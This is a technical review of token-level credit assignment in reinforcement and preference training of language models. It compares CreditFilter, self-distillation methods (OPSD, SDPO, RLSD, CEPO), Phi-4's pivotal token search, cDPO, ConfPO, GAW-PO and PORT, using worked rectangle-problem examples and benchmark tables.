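Suppose a model has to find the area of a rectangle 5 wide and 8 long. It writes the ten tokens "So the area is 5 × 8 = 40." and then answers 40. For the first token, it gave "So" a probability of 61% and split the rest among 39 unlikely alternatives. For the operator, it gave "×" 55% and "+" 45%. It gave each of the other eight tokens a probability close to 100%, with "the" the lowest of the eight. If "×" always leads to the right answer and "+" never does, the true token advantage is 0.45 for "×" and essentially zero for the other nine.

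For OAR-P, assume the rescaled influence is 1 for "40" (which the answer copies), 0.2 for "5", "×" and "8", and 0 for the other tokens. The table gives the resulting weights, scaled to average 1 over the ten tokens.

| Token | CreditFilter | Margin | OAR-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| So | 3.17 | 1.43 | 0 |
| the | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0 |
| × | 1.59 | 2.86 | 1.11 |
| 5 and 8, each | 0.63 | 0.71 | 1.11 |
| 40 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 6.67 |
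| each of the rest | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0 |

Each rule gives the most weight to a different token. Here the right token gets the most weight under the margin rule, but that rule would give just as much weight to a harmless choice between two synonyms.

Now suppose the model samples "+" and answers 13. CreditFilter gives the mistaken "+" 2.4 times the average penalty. The margin rule gives it only 0.29 times the average, the smallest share in the response, because the choice was close. Both methods still outperformed their baselines, which suggests that accurate placement of the penalty doesn't fully explain their gains.

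### Gains that depend on the baseline

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with DAPO on the same problems as Zhao and colleagues. Their plain DAPO run reached 89.2% on MATH500, 33.3% on AIME 2024 and 25.4% on AIME 2025, while the first of Zhao and colleagues' DAPO runs reached 83.0%, 24.4% and 17.7%. This gap is about as large as CreditFilter's gain, and CreditFilter's scores are close to the stronger baseline. The comparison isn't exact, since Wang and colleagues used larger batches and reported their best checkpoint, but part of CreditFilter's gain may come from fixing a weak training setup.

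Results for the 20% mask on this model have also varied. Wang and colleagues found gains of about one point or less on these three benchmarks. With their released training script, Zhao and colleagues found almost no change on MATH500 and gains of nearly 6 points on both AIME sets. When they applied the batch-wide rule in their own DAPO setup, accuracy fell by 3 to 9 points. The script ranks tokens in groups of 32 responses and recomputes their entropy at every update. It also differs in several other settings, so the choice of tokens is only one possible cause of the different results.

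OAR-G also performed inconsistently when Pala and colleagues, a separate group, tested it. It scored 2.2 points above GRPO on Qwen3-4B but 2.0 points below it on Qwen3-8B.

Longer responses complicate several of the comparisons, because longer reasoning can raise accuracy on hard problems by itself. The entropy mask, CreditFilter, the margin rule and the sensitivity rule all lengthened responses. CreditFilter with random ranks is a partial control. It trained on about 5 billion tokens, compared with 2.9 billion for DAPO and 6 billion for standard CreditFilter, but scored only 1 to 4 points above DAPO, so more training tokens alone don't explain CreditFilter's lead.

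All of these studies trained models on mathematics, mostly Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. GRAIL's gains of 2.6 to 3.8 points on a distilled Llama model and two OctoThinker models are some evidence that the benefit isn't specific to Qwen. None of the studies compares entropy, margin and influence under the same weighting formula with repeated runs. Such a comparison would show whether the choice of tokens matters more than the rest of the training setup.

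## What happens when credit comes from a model that has seen the answer?

Training sets for mathematics and code often pair a question with extra information, such as the correct answer, a worked solution or the error message from a failed program. On-policy self-distillation turns this information into a training signal for each token. The model answers the question, then recomputes the probability of each token in its response with the extra information in the prompt, and training uses the change in probability. Recomputing takes one forward pass over existing text, so it needs far less compute than sampling continuations.

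### One token, read twice

Take the earlier problem of a rectangle with a perimeter of 26 whose length is 3 more than its width. The model has found a width of 5 and is about to compute the length. From the question alone, it gives "+" a probability of 0.60 and "−" a probability of 0.40. With a worked solution in the prompt, followed by the same partial response, it gives them 0.90 and 0.10. If P is the first distribution and P⁺ the second, the signal for a sampled token is

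Δ = log P⁺(token) − log P(token)

This is +0.41 for "+" and −1.39 for "−". Researchers call the model with the extra information the teacher and the model without it the student.

One way to use the comparison is to copy the teacher's whole distribution. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a critical review of the field, describe the two best-known methods of this kind. OPSD, which takes its name from the general approach, gives the teacher a worked solution. It samples one response of up to 1,024 tokens and minimizes, at every position, the KL divergence between the two distributions:

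KL = Σᵥ P⁺(v) · log(P⁺(v) / P(v))

The sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary and comes to 0.23 in the example. Ignoring OPSD's cap on each term, the update pushes "+" up in proportion to 0.90 − 0.60 and pushes "−" down by the same amount, whichever of the two the student wrote. SDPO works similarly, but its teacher receives feedback, such as the error message from running the student's code. OPSD's teacher keeps its starting weights, while the weights of SDPO's teacher slowly follow the student's.

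### Scaling the verifier's reward

Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, keep GRPO's advantage A and use the teacher only to adjust its size. Their method, RLSD, computes

w = (P⁺(token) / P(token))^sign(A)

credit = A · [(1 − λ) + λ · clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)]

The exponent is +1 in correct responses and −1 in wrong ones, so tokens the teacher favours get more of the reward and less of the penalty. The table applies the formula to the rectangle example, using ε = 0.2, λ = 0.5 and the advantages from the earlier group of eight.

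| Sampled token | Response | w | w after clipping | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | correct, A = +1.73 | 1.50 | 1.2 | +1.90 |
| + | wrong, A = −0.58 | 0.67 | 0.8 | −0.52 |
| − | wrong, A = −0.58 | 4.00 | 1.2 | −0.64 |

Clipping stops one token from dominating the response. Without it, if the teacher gave "−" a probability of 0.001, w would be 400, and that token would receive more of the penalty than hundreds of others combined. As with the earlier token weights, the sign of the credit stays the same.

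In the second row, OPSD would make the correct "+" more likely even though the response failed later, whereas RLSD still penalizes it, only less. Yang and colleagues accept this drawback of RLSD because they consider the verifier more reliable than the teacher for deciding the direction of an update.

In the RLSD experiments, λ starts at 0.5 and falls to zero over the first 50 of 200 steps. RLSD therefore changes a token's credit by at most 10%, and for the last 150 steps it is ordinary GRPO. It still averaged 56.2% on five visual reasoning benchmarks, compared with 53.9% for GRPO. The gain is surprisingly large for such a small adjustment, and the reported averages have no error bars.

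### When the ratio measures credit

The ratio P⁺/P has a close connection to the success probabilities V and Q. Suppose that the extra information is the correct final answer, and that seeing it affects the next token exactly as knowing that the response will end with that answer would. Bayes' rule then gives

P⁺(token) / P(token) = Q / V

In the earlier example with two decisive tokens, the ratio would be 2.8 for the substitution that raised V from 0.25 to 0.70, 1.43 for the later check, and 1 for every other token.

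In practice, an answer in the prompt may also change the model's style or make it less hesitant. A worked solution departs further from the ideal case because the ratio then measures how well a token fits that particular solution. If the solution uses the quadratic formula, a student that starts to complete the square may get a low ratio even though its method works.

*CEPO* (Heakl, Shaker et al., 2026) tries to remove effects that any answer in the prompt would have. It replaces P with P⁻, the model's distribution when its prompt contains a wrong answer from a failed response. If the correct and wrong answers raise the probability of "So" equally, the ratio P⁺/P⁻ stays at 1. A step that fits only the correct answer gets a high ratio. The rest of the formula is the same as RLSD's.

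### Acting as if the answer were visible

A student trained to copy a teacher that has seen the solution can learn to behave as if it had seen the solution too. Yang and colleagues call this information leakage. Given only the question, one of their OPSD models cites a "reference solution" and rechecks its calculation because the two don't match.

*Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) describes student models that mention "the given solution" when their prompt contains only a question. The paper suggests that these models have absorbed habits that make sense only when a solution is provided. Such habits are a shortcut because they depend on information that is missing at test time.

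Yang and colleagues counted such references over 100 steps of OPSD training. The count kept rising, while validation accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell. Copying only the teacher's most probable token caused the most leakage. Restricting the update to the student's own most probable token caused the least, but the count still rose.

The student cannot legitimately learn the part of the teacher's behaviour that depends on seeing the solution. Suppose a problem has two standard methods, each used by half of the possible reference solutions, and the teacher gives probability 0.9 to whichever method its solution uses. A student without the solution does best to give each method 0.5, which leaves a KL divergence of 0.37 nats. Yang and colleagues prove that this remaining divergence equals the mutual information between the next token and the hidden solution. The student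 can reduce it only by memorizing which solution goes with which training problem.

Yang and colleagues also show that the remainder has no effect on the average gradient and only adds noise. Their argument that this noise builds up into memorization is informal, so the proof doesn't show that leakage has to happen. A simpler mechanism may also contribute to leakage. The teacher has a solution in its prompt and sometimes refers to it, so a student that copies the teacher's probabilities also learns to make those references.

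Leakage could also appear as missing hesitation. Robert and Qader describe work in which teachers that were given a solution made words such as "wait" and "maybe" less likely, and models trained to reason at length lost up to 17% of their accuracy in relative terms. However, in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) found the same pressure against these words both in setups that improved and in setups that got worse. Relaxing the loss on those words barely changed how often the student used them.

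### Does copying the teacher make models worse?

Heakl and colleagues write that OPSD and SDPO scored below the untrained model on four of five benchmarks, but their detailed results differ slightly. On the 2-billion-parameter model, both methods scored below the untrained model on all five. On the 4-billion-parameter model, SDPO did so on all five and OPSD on three. The table gives average accuracy in percent for their two models and for the larger model that Yang and colleagues trained, which was tested on a different set of benchmarks.

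| Method | 2B (Heakl and colleagues) | 4B (Heakl and colleagues) | 8B (Yang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | 39.7 | 58.4 | 51.5 |
| GRPO | 41.2 | 57.4 | 53.9 |
| OPSD | 35.0 | 56.2 | 52.5 |
| SDPO | 35.7 | 55.8 | 52.7 |
| RLSD | 41.0 | 58.5 | 56.2 |
| CEPO | 43.4 | 60.6 | – |

The RLSD figure for the 2B model is the mean of its five scores, because the average Heakl and colleagues report, 40.05, doesn't match those scores.

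Heakl and colleagues attribute the losses to leakage, but GRPO, which can't leak an answer, also fell below the untrained 4B model. The kind of information given to the teacher may also matter. Heakl and colleagues gave their OPSD teacher only the final answer, while Yang and colleagues gave theirs a full reasoning trace, and OPSD then did better than the untrained model. CEPO's lead is also hard to interpret, because its learning rate was five times that of the other methods.

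Self-distillation has done better on programming tasks. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, Robert and Qader cite scores of 48.8% for SDPO with execution feedback and 41.2% for GRPO. They also describe a study of Qwen3-8B in which self-distillation raised the success rate of a single attempt from 71.9% to 73.4% but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts from 83.6% to 78.5%, a drop that average accuracy doesn't show.

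Studies disagree on how much self-distillation makes a model forget. One study in the review found that it preserves earlier abilities better than ordinary fine-tuning does. Another found that it causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning with a sparse reward, and that it can collapse when a model learns several tasks in sequence. The SDPO paper instead found less forgetting than with GRPO. Robert and Qader note that this last comparison used a single task, but they consider the disagreement unresolved.

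### How much the answer contributes

Seeing a solution helps the teacher solve problems. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model continued from partial responses that had led to failure. It reached a correct answer 77% of the time with the solution in its prompt, 61% with only the final answer, and 37% with neither.

A teacher model that has seen the answer can still miss a mistake in a partial solution. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, asked teachers whether partial solutions were correct so far. Even with the worked solution, Qwen3 models flagged only 13% to 26% of the partial solutions that contained an error. The teachers often recovered from such errors when they continued the solutions themselves, so they may have solved the problem afresh without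 locating the mistake.

Students also learn little from the teacher's access to the solution. Qiu and Agarwal let the teacher use Qwen3's thinking mode and trained the student without it. Students whose teachers saw only the problem did better than those whose teachers had the solution, by 15.2 points on the 4B model and 8.6 on the 8B model. Most of the benefit in this setup seems to come from the teacher's thinking mode.

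Zhang and colleagues found a small benefit from the solution on Qwen3-1.7B. Training raised accuracy by 1.8 points with no reference, 1.7 with the answer to a different problem, and 3.1 with a polished solution. The solution's 1.3-point advantage over no reference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the student's training responses were long thinking traces instead of short direct answers, training lowered accuracy.

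Whether the solution shown to the teacher is correct may matter little, because so few tokens depend on it. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) gave teachers a stronger model's solutions, which ended in either a right or a wrong answer. On text problems, the students improved by 1.95 points in both cases. The two kinds of solution pushed most tokens in nearly the same direction and differed mainly near the final answer, which made up 0.7% of the tokens, and 69% of responses hit the length limit before giving an answer. The wrong solutions came from problems that the stronger model sometimes solved, so they were probably near misses.

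### Three checks on likelihood-based credit

Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, propose three checks before training treats a change in probability as credit:

1. Does the score track success?
2. Did someone write the feedback after reading the response it scores? If so, a high score may only mean that the feedback describes that response well.
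3. What does the training loss do with the score?

They applied the checks to gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on AIME 2025. A judge model wrote one helpful and one misleading comment on each response, and each token's score was its log-probability given the helpful comment minus its log-probability given the misleading one. If the helpful comment affected the model's predictions exactly as knowing that the response will succeed would, and the misleading comment as knowing that it will fail would, this score would equal the token's effect on the log-odds of success.

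For the first check, Nguyen and colleagues averaged the scores over each response and measured how often a correct response scored higher than a wrong one. For responses to the same prompt, true token advantages would reliably put the correct response first, because their sum is positive for correct responses and negative for wrong ones. The actual scores did so 50.5% of the time, no better than chance. A judge model with the same inputs picked the better solution about 94% of the time, so the inputs contained enough information to do much better. A score could still rank the options correctly at each position and fail this test if its scale varied between positions, but the result is strong evidence against using these scores as credit.

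The second check didn't support the score either. Comments written for the same response gave 58.8%, while comments written for other responses to the same problem gave 51.2% or 41.6%, depending on their form.

The third check added the score to the outcome advantage in five ways. Accuracy was between 24.2% and 33.9%, compared with 64.2% for outcome rewards alone. In a separate analysis, the most uncertain tenth of tokens held 57% to 71% of the total token credit by absolute size. The signal was therefore concentrated, but not on tokens correctly identified as important.

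The same first check gave a very different result in biology. Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with SDPO on science questions from SciKnowEval and gave the teacher the correct answer. The scores ranked a correct response above a wrong one 92.4% of the time with thinking mode off and 81.3% with it on. Accuracy on 50 held-out questions rose from 31.5% to 58.3% with thinking mode off and from 26.3% to 54.3% with it on.

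These gains are relative to the untrained model, with no GRPO run for comparison. A teacher that sees the correct answer will also favour a response that states it, so the scores could distinguish right responses from wrong ones through the answer tokens alone. The biology result shows that self-distillation can generalize to new questions, but not that the scores identified the decisive steps in the reasoning.

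### Using the model's own solutions

Shan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Own Solutions*, need no outside answer. Their method, SC-GRPO, puts one of the model's own correct responses in the prompt and rereads the others from the same group. If D is the resulting KL divergence at a position, the weight on the GRPO credit there is

f = D / (D + c)

The constant c is usually the 75th percentile of D in the batch, so about three-quarters of tokens keep less than half of their credit. The weight depends on how much the whole distribution changed, so in the rectangle example it would be the same for "+" and "−", and the verifier's reward would determine the direction.

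SC-GRPO uses these weights when two to seven of the eight responses in a group are correct. When all eight are wrong, it gives a small bonus to responses that differ from a randomly chosen failure. It averaged 47.4% across five benchmarks in mathematics, programming and agent tasks, compared with 39.4% for GRPO and 41.6% for DAPO.

In the LiveCodeBench ablation, GRPO scored 39.6%. Adding the token weights raised this to 41.4%, and then adding the bonus for failed groups raised it to 43.2%, so half of the gain came from exploration rather than token credit. SDPO, which used the same correct responses as hints, scored 41.5%, so on this test the weights alone did no better than copying the teacher.

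Shan and colleagues tried five versions of GRPO with an added copying loss, and all scored below GRPO alone, at 34.4% to 39.1%. Nguyen and colleagues' added scores also failed, although neither result rules out that copying could work as the sole objective.

### Directing several rewards to different tokens

Many tasks have more than one verifier. A database query may earn one reward for its format, one for running without an error and one for returning the right result. GDPO, a variant of GRPO, computes a separate advantage for each reward, adds them up and gives every token the sum. If a query has the right format but uses the wrong column, the tokens naming that column may get credit for the format.

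Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, send each advantage mainly to the tokens it concerns. Their method, MRTPO, rereads the response with the information from every verifier in the prompt, then again with one verifier's information removed. The relevance q of a token to that verifier's reward is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two predictions, divided by log 2 before taking the root. The token's weight for that reward is

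w = 0.5 + 0.5 · q / (average q in the response)

Suppose the format advantage is +1 and the result advantage is −1. If all tokens get equal credit, the two cancel at every token. If the wrong column is three times as relevant to the result as the average token and irrelevant to the format, its credit is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. A format tag with the two relevances swapped gets +1.5. MRTPO then rescales the credit and limits how much one token can accumulate from several rewards.

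On database queries, MRTPO averaged 68.6% with a 3B model and 73.2% with a 7B model, compared with 67.3% and 71.6% for GDPO. It gained 2.4 and 3.2 points on IFBench, which tests models on instructions with constraints that didn't appear in training. In tool use, its final accuracy was close to GDPO's, but it learned the required format much sooner. After ten steps, 97% of its test responses had the right format, compared with 2% for GDPO.

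When Zhai and colleagues shuffled the weights within each response, the 7B model's average on database queries fell to 71.0%, slightly below GDPO, so the placement of the credit matters. Using one shared set of weights for all rewards, instead of a separate set for each, gave 72.6% and kept most of the gain.

In the instruction-following task, Zhai and colleagues also compared the weights with the text that each verifier checks. For constraints on how a response must end, the required phrase made up about 4% of the tokens but received about 40% of the total relevance. This is unusually direct evidence that rereading can locate the tokens behind a reward, though a fixed phrase is much easier to locate than a mistake in a long proof. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that more efficient optimization also makes a misspecified reward easier to optimize.

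## How does preference training target the tokens that matter?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same credit problem as training on outcome rewards, because one label covers two whole responses, the preferred and the rejected. But its data exist before training starts, so researchers can search for decisive tokens once and reuse the result.

### One label for two responses

Let π be the model in training and π_ref a frozen copy of the starting model. The quantity R(y) = log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] measures how much more likely training has made response y to prompt x. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, give the DPO loss for a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ as

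loss = −log σ(β · [R(y⁺) − R(y⁻)])

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The loss falls as the gap between the two R values grows. The constant β, often 0.1, limits how far the model moves from its starting point. With a smaller β, the gap has to grow larger before the loss levels off.

A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so R is too:

R(y) = Σₜ log [π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)]

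Every term has the same weight, so a training step gives each token of the preferred response a credit of +c and each token of the rejected response −c, where c = β · σ(−β · gap). With β = 0.1, c starts at 0.05 and falls to about 0.005 when the gap reaches 30.

In the earlier rectangle problem, suppose the preferred response is "The sides are 5 and 8, so the area is 40" and the rejected one is "The width is 5, so the length is 5 − 3 = 2 and the area is 10." The rejected response goes wrong at the minus sign, but the correct words "width is 5" get the same −0.05 as the minus sign does. If both responses had opened with identical text, the credits on that text would cancel exactly, because the same token in the same context has the same gradient. The credits stop canceling at the first difference, even if both responses are still correct there.

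The loss also depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, so training can reduce the loss while making the preferred response less likely, as long as the rejected one's likelihood falls more. *Critical Tokens Matter* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2024) reports this in a DPO run on grade-school problems. Deng and colleagues found a similar effect under GRPO, where penalizing nearly correct answers held back the likelihood of correct ones.

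### Phi-4's pivotal token search

In December 2024, Microsoft released Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model trained partly on preference pairs in which each response is a single token. In *Phi-4 Technical Report*, Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) illustrate the idea with a math solution written by GPT-4o. They estimated the chance of success after each token from 529 continuations. The chance started at 31% and jumped when the model wrote "negative" (probability 0.31) instead of the likelier "product". A later token, "a" (probability 0.12), put the answer at risk again. If the whole solution were used as a preferred response, DPO would also strongly reinforce "a", because unlikely tokens have large gradients.

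Pivotal token search looks for such jumps in a complete response to a question with a known answer:

1. Estimate the chance of success at the start and end of a stretch of text by sampling continuations.
2. If the two estimates differ by less than a threshold, drop the stretch.
3. Otherwise, cut the stretch in two and repeat the process on each part until only single tokens remain.

Suppose a 40-token response to the rectangle problem fails because its 24th token is "−". The chance of success is 0.50 at the prompt, 0.59 just before the "−" and 0.05 just after it. With a threshold of 0.2, the search drops tokens 1–20, where the chance rises only from 0.50 to 0.59, and tokens 31–40, where the chance is already close to zero. Four more cuts isolate the "−". In total, the search samples continuations at seven positions instead of 40.

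The new pair's prompt is the question plus the first 23 tokens. The preferred response is "+" and the rejected response is "−", both taken from continuations the search already sampled. Suppose the model gives "+" a probability of 0.60 and "−" 0.40, and that "+" leads to success 95% of the time. Because both tokens follow the same text, the DPO gradient at the output layer raises the score of "+", lowers that of "−" by the same amount, and leaves all other tokens' scores unchanged. Once training has widened the gap between the two scores by 2, the odds of "+" over "−" have risen from 1.5 to 11, and the chance of success from this point has risen from 59% to 88%.

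Abdin and colleagues used only questions that the model answers correctly 20% to 80% of the time, because pivotal tokens are rare when a question is very easy or very hard. This is consistent with the fixed total of forking value, which shrinks towards zero for both kinds of question.

The search can miss pivotal tokens. If one token in a stretch of text raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9 and a later one lowers it back to 0.5, the search drops both because the chance is the same at both ends of the stretch. Abdin and colleagues guarantee that the search finds every pivotal token only when the chance of success moves almost steadily in one direction.

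Many pivotal tokens aren't mistakes. In one algebra problem, the model succeeded more often when it cross-multiplied than when it multiplied both sides by each denominator separately, although both methods are valid. The preference pairs steer the model towards methods it carries out well, so another model might need different pairs.

After this stage, Phi-4 went through a second round of DPO on about 850,000 full-length pairs, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows scores in percent for each stage alone and for both together.

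| Benchmark | Before DPO | Pivotal pairs | Full-length pairs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| Arena-Hard (chat, with a model as judge) | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 82.8 | 86.1 | 71.8 | 75.5 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 66.2 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 63.0 |

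The pivotal pairs account for essentially all of the gain on MATH. They also raised the DROP score, which the full-length pairs then lowered. Either stage alone lowered the IFEval score. However, the two stages used different questions and took their labels from different sources. A comparison with full-length pairs from the same questions would show how much of the gain comes from isolating the token.

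The search gives direct evidence that a token affects whether the answer passes the check. However, 53% of the pairs came from multiple-choice questions, where faulty reasoning can still lead to the correct answer choice.

### Penalizing the tokens that ruin an answer

A month before the Phi-4 report, Lin and colleagues had looked for what they call critical tokens in wrong responses by sampling 64 continuations after each token. The critical token is the first one after which no continuation reaches the correct answer, provided that fewer than 5% do so after any later token. They found one in 199 of 200 wrong responses by Llama-3-8B. This is expected, because a response that ends in a wrong answer must lose its last chance of a correct one at some point. The more informative test was to ban the critical token and let the model choose another. About 30% of the continuations then reached the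 correct answer. In one solution, the critical token was "owed", and replacing it with "paid" made a correct answer much more likely.

The critical token differed from the human-annotated mistake in 65% of the wrong responses on GSM8K and 87% of those on MATH. On MATH, it came before the mistake in 56 cases and after it in 31.

On GSM8K, this search takes about 580,000 generated tokens per response. Lin and colleagues' training method, cDPO, therefore uses a substitute called contrastive estimation. They fine-tune one copy of the model on its correct responses and another on its most common wrong ones. If P_c and P_w are the probabilities that these copies give a token, its score at the setting they used is

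s = (P_c² / P_w) / Z

where Z makes the scores of all possible next tokens add up to 1. Each token in the rejected response then gets the weight 1 − s. Suppose the copy trained on correct responses gives "+" 0.8 and "−" 0.2, and the other copy gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The scores are 0.96 for "+" and 0.04 for "−". A rejected "−" keeps 96% of its penalty, while a "+" in a response that failed for another reason keeps only 4%.

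Every token in a preferred response keeps a weight of 1. Lin and colleagues reason that favouring some tokens of a correct answer could indirectly penalize other valid tokens, because the probabilities at each position must add up to 1.

The continuations show that critical tokens cause failures, but cDPO doesn't use the continuations to compute its training weights. When the two copies give a token the same probability, s equals that probability. A harmless choice among ten equally likely phrasings then has an s of 0.1 and keeps 90% of its penalty, almost as much as the mistaken minus sign. cDPO therefore weights tokens partly by how unlikely they are.

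The table shows average accuracy in percent across two Llama-3 models and DeepSeekMath-7B. RPO is a version of DPO that adds a term to keep the preferred response likely.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| base model | 67.0 | 30.1 |
| DPO | 70.5 | 29.4 |
| RPO | 75.4 | 32.3 |
| cDPO | 77.2 | 33.4 |

RPO achieves almost three-quarters of cDPO's gain over DPO without selecting any tokens. Lin and colleagues also doubled the learning rate for cDPO to make up for the weights below 1 on rejected tokens. But preferred tokens keep their full weight, so the higher learning rate doubles their contribution to each update. A run that gave every rejected token cDPO's average weight would show how much the selection adds.

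Another approach changes the preference pairs themselves. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pair-wise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4 to correct only the faulty parts of each rejected response, then treats the corrected version as the preferred one. It also gives extra weight to the tokens that differ between the two responses, especially those to which the model assigns low probability. On four question-answering datasets, average accuracy was 61.3% with DPO, 62.5% with the weights alone, 63.4% with the edited pairs alone and 65.1% with both. Editing the pairs helped more than weighting the tokens, although some of the benefit may come from GPT-4's knowledge.

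### Training on low-confidence tokens

*ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler rule that needs no second model. It trains on a token only if the token's probability is at or below the average for its response. The rule applies equally to preferred and rejected responses, and it selects about 40% of tokens at the start of training and 45% to 49% at the end. ConfPO builds on SimPO, a DPO variant that has no reference model and averages log-probabilities over a response instead of summing them.

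In a preliminary experiment, Yoon and colleagues trained on only the high-confidence tokens. The model learned to use those tokens to distinguish preferred from rejected responses, but its answers didn't improve. Training on only the low-confidence tokens worked better than training on all of them.

The main results are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT-4 judge compares answers to chat prompts and a correction reduces its bias towards long ones:

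| Starting model | SimPO | Random tokens | ConfPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 27.1 | 23.3 | 28.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 27.0 | 24.0 | 28.3 |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | 37.0 | – | 39.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | 48.8 | – | 49.1 |

The random control used the same number of tokens as ConfPO and did worse than SimPO, so the choice of tokens matters. Applying the rule to DPO gave larger gains, 5.2 points on the Mistral base model and 4.0 on the Llama base model. Part of ConfPO's lead over SimPO could come from tuning, because ConfPO used its own settings for β and the target margin.

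Low probability shows that a token is surprising, which is at best correlated with its being the reason for the preference. The filter selects unusual but correct phrases and misses mistakes to which the model assigns high probability, so those mistakes go unpenalized.

Yoon and colleagues also tested for over-optimization, where answers get worse as the model moves further from its starting point, even though the training objective keeps improving. They trained models with a range of settings and plotted win rate against KL divergence, which measures how far the model has moved. On both base models, ConfPO had a higher win rate than SimPO at the same KL divergence. However, a model also decides which answers win, so the test can't detect flaws that this judge overlooks.

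### Sparing tokens that help the preferred response

Dutulescu and colleagues' method, GAW-PO (October 2026), estimates how penalizing a rejected token would affect the preferred response. It uses the coupling between gradients that also explains the reversals under GRPO. Let gₜ be the gradient of the rejected token's log-probability. GAW-PO takes its inner product with the gradient of the preferred response in the same pair, and with the average gradient of all preferred responses in the dataset. If sₜ is the larger of the two, the token's weight is

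wₜ = σ(−sₜ / m)

where m is the largest absolute score in that response. A token whose gradient points the same way as the preferred response's gets a weight as low as 0.27. An unrelated token gets 0.5, and one that strongly conflicts gets at most 0.73. Every rejected token therefore loses at least a quarter of its penalty, while preferred tokens keep a weight of 1.

To save computation, Dutulescu and colleagues measure the gradients on a small set of added parameters. Computing the weights still took 63 GPU-hours, compared with about 40 for a training run, but other runs on the same data can reuse the weights. In one rejected response that classifies chemical oxides, "acid" gets a low weight where it is correct and a high one where it is wrong.

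A seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model trained with GAW-PO on 209,000 preference pairs averaged 42.0% on 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, programming and question answering. The same model averaged 41.0% with DPO and 41.3% with the best competing method. GAW-PO's learning rate was five times DPO's, which could explain a lead of this size.

The experiments with smaller values of β are more convincing, because both methods used the same learning rate. DPO did best around β = 0.02 and lost almost all its performance at 0.002. GAW-PO kept improving and reached its best average there. Dutulescu and colleagues then replaced its weights with two controls at β = 0.002:

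| Weights on rejected tokens | Average of 11 | HumanEval+ (programming) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAW-PO | 47.8 | 75.4 | 76.6 |
| 0.489 for every token | 45.7 | 62.4 | 76.7 |
| random, between 0 and 1 | 44.5 | 53.9 | 76.6 |

Roughly halving the penalty on every rejected token prevents most of the collapse. Using gradients to place the penalties adds another 2.1 points, more than half of which come from HumanEval+. The placement makes no difference on MATH.

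GAW-PO's score predicts the side effects of a penalty, but it doesn't identify the reason for the preference. A harmless remark and a serious error can get similar weights if both are unrelated to the preferred response. The β experiments usefully test stability under aggressive training, but they don't report KL divergence or include mislabeled pairs.

### Weighting tokens when labels are wrong

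If an annotator picks the wrong response, DPO reinforces the worse answer and penalizes the better one. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT* (November 2026), derive a weight that should limit the damage. It shrinks exponentially with the chance that the label is wrong multiplied by the size of the token-level gradient. Neither quantity is readily available during training, so PORT substitutes a comparison of ranks. F⁺ is the percentile rank of the t-th preferred token's probability among all tokens in the batch, and F⁻ is the same for the t-th rejected token. Both tokens get the weight

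wₜ = 1.5 · exp(−0.3 · (F⁻ − F⁺))

The weight is 1.29 if the rejected token is at the 90th percentile and the preferred token is at the 40th, and 1.74 if the ranks are reversed. Even the most suspicious position has a weight of 1.11, so PORT increases every token's weight relative to DPO, but by different amounts.

The rank difference is a loose substitute for the quantity it replaces. The correlation between them over 8,752 tokens was 0.45, so the rank difference accounts for about a fifth of the variance. PORT also pairs tokens by position, so it may compare a verb in one response with a comma in the other. Neither step tests whether a token is responsible for the preference. The experiments introduce artificial errors by reversing whole pairs of responses, so they don't mark individual tokens as mislabeled either.

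With 30% of the labels flipped, PORT scored better than DPO on AlpacaFarm, a set of instruction-following tasks. On LLaMA2-7B, GPT-4 preferred PORT's answers to the starting model's 67.6% of the time, compared with 56.8% for DPO and 64.8% for SamS, a method that chooses which pairs to train on. On Qwen3-4B, PORT and SamS were about equal, at 53.6% and 53.8%.

On Anthropic's harmlessness data, Zhu and colleagues varied the share of flipped labels and measured how often a classifier rated the answers safe:

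| Flipped labels | DPO | β-DPO | PORT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45% | 54% | 56% |
| 30% | 42% | 51% | 55% |
| 40% | 38% | 47% | 53% |

β-DPO adjusts β during training but doesn't weight individual tokens. Each safety rate comes from 100 prompts, so its standard error is about 5 percentage points. PORT's lead over DPO is probably real, but its lead over β-DPO could be chance. The classifier also gives credit for irrelevant answers. When a prompt asked how to push a sister into a river, the PORT model chatted about Mother's Day, and the classifier rated this harmless.

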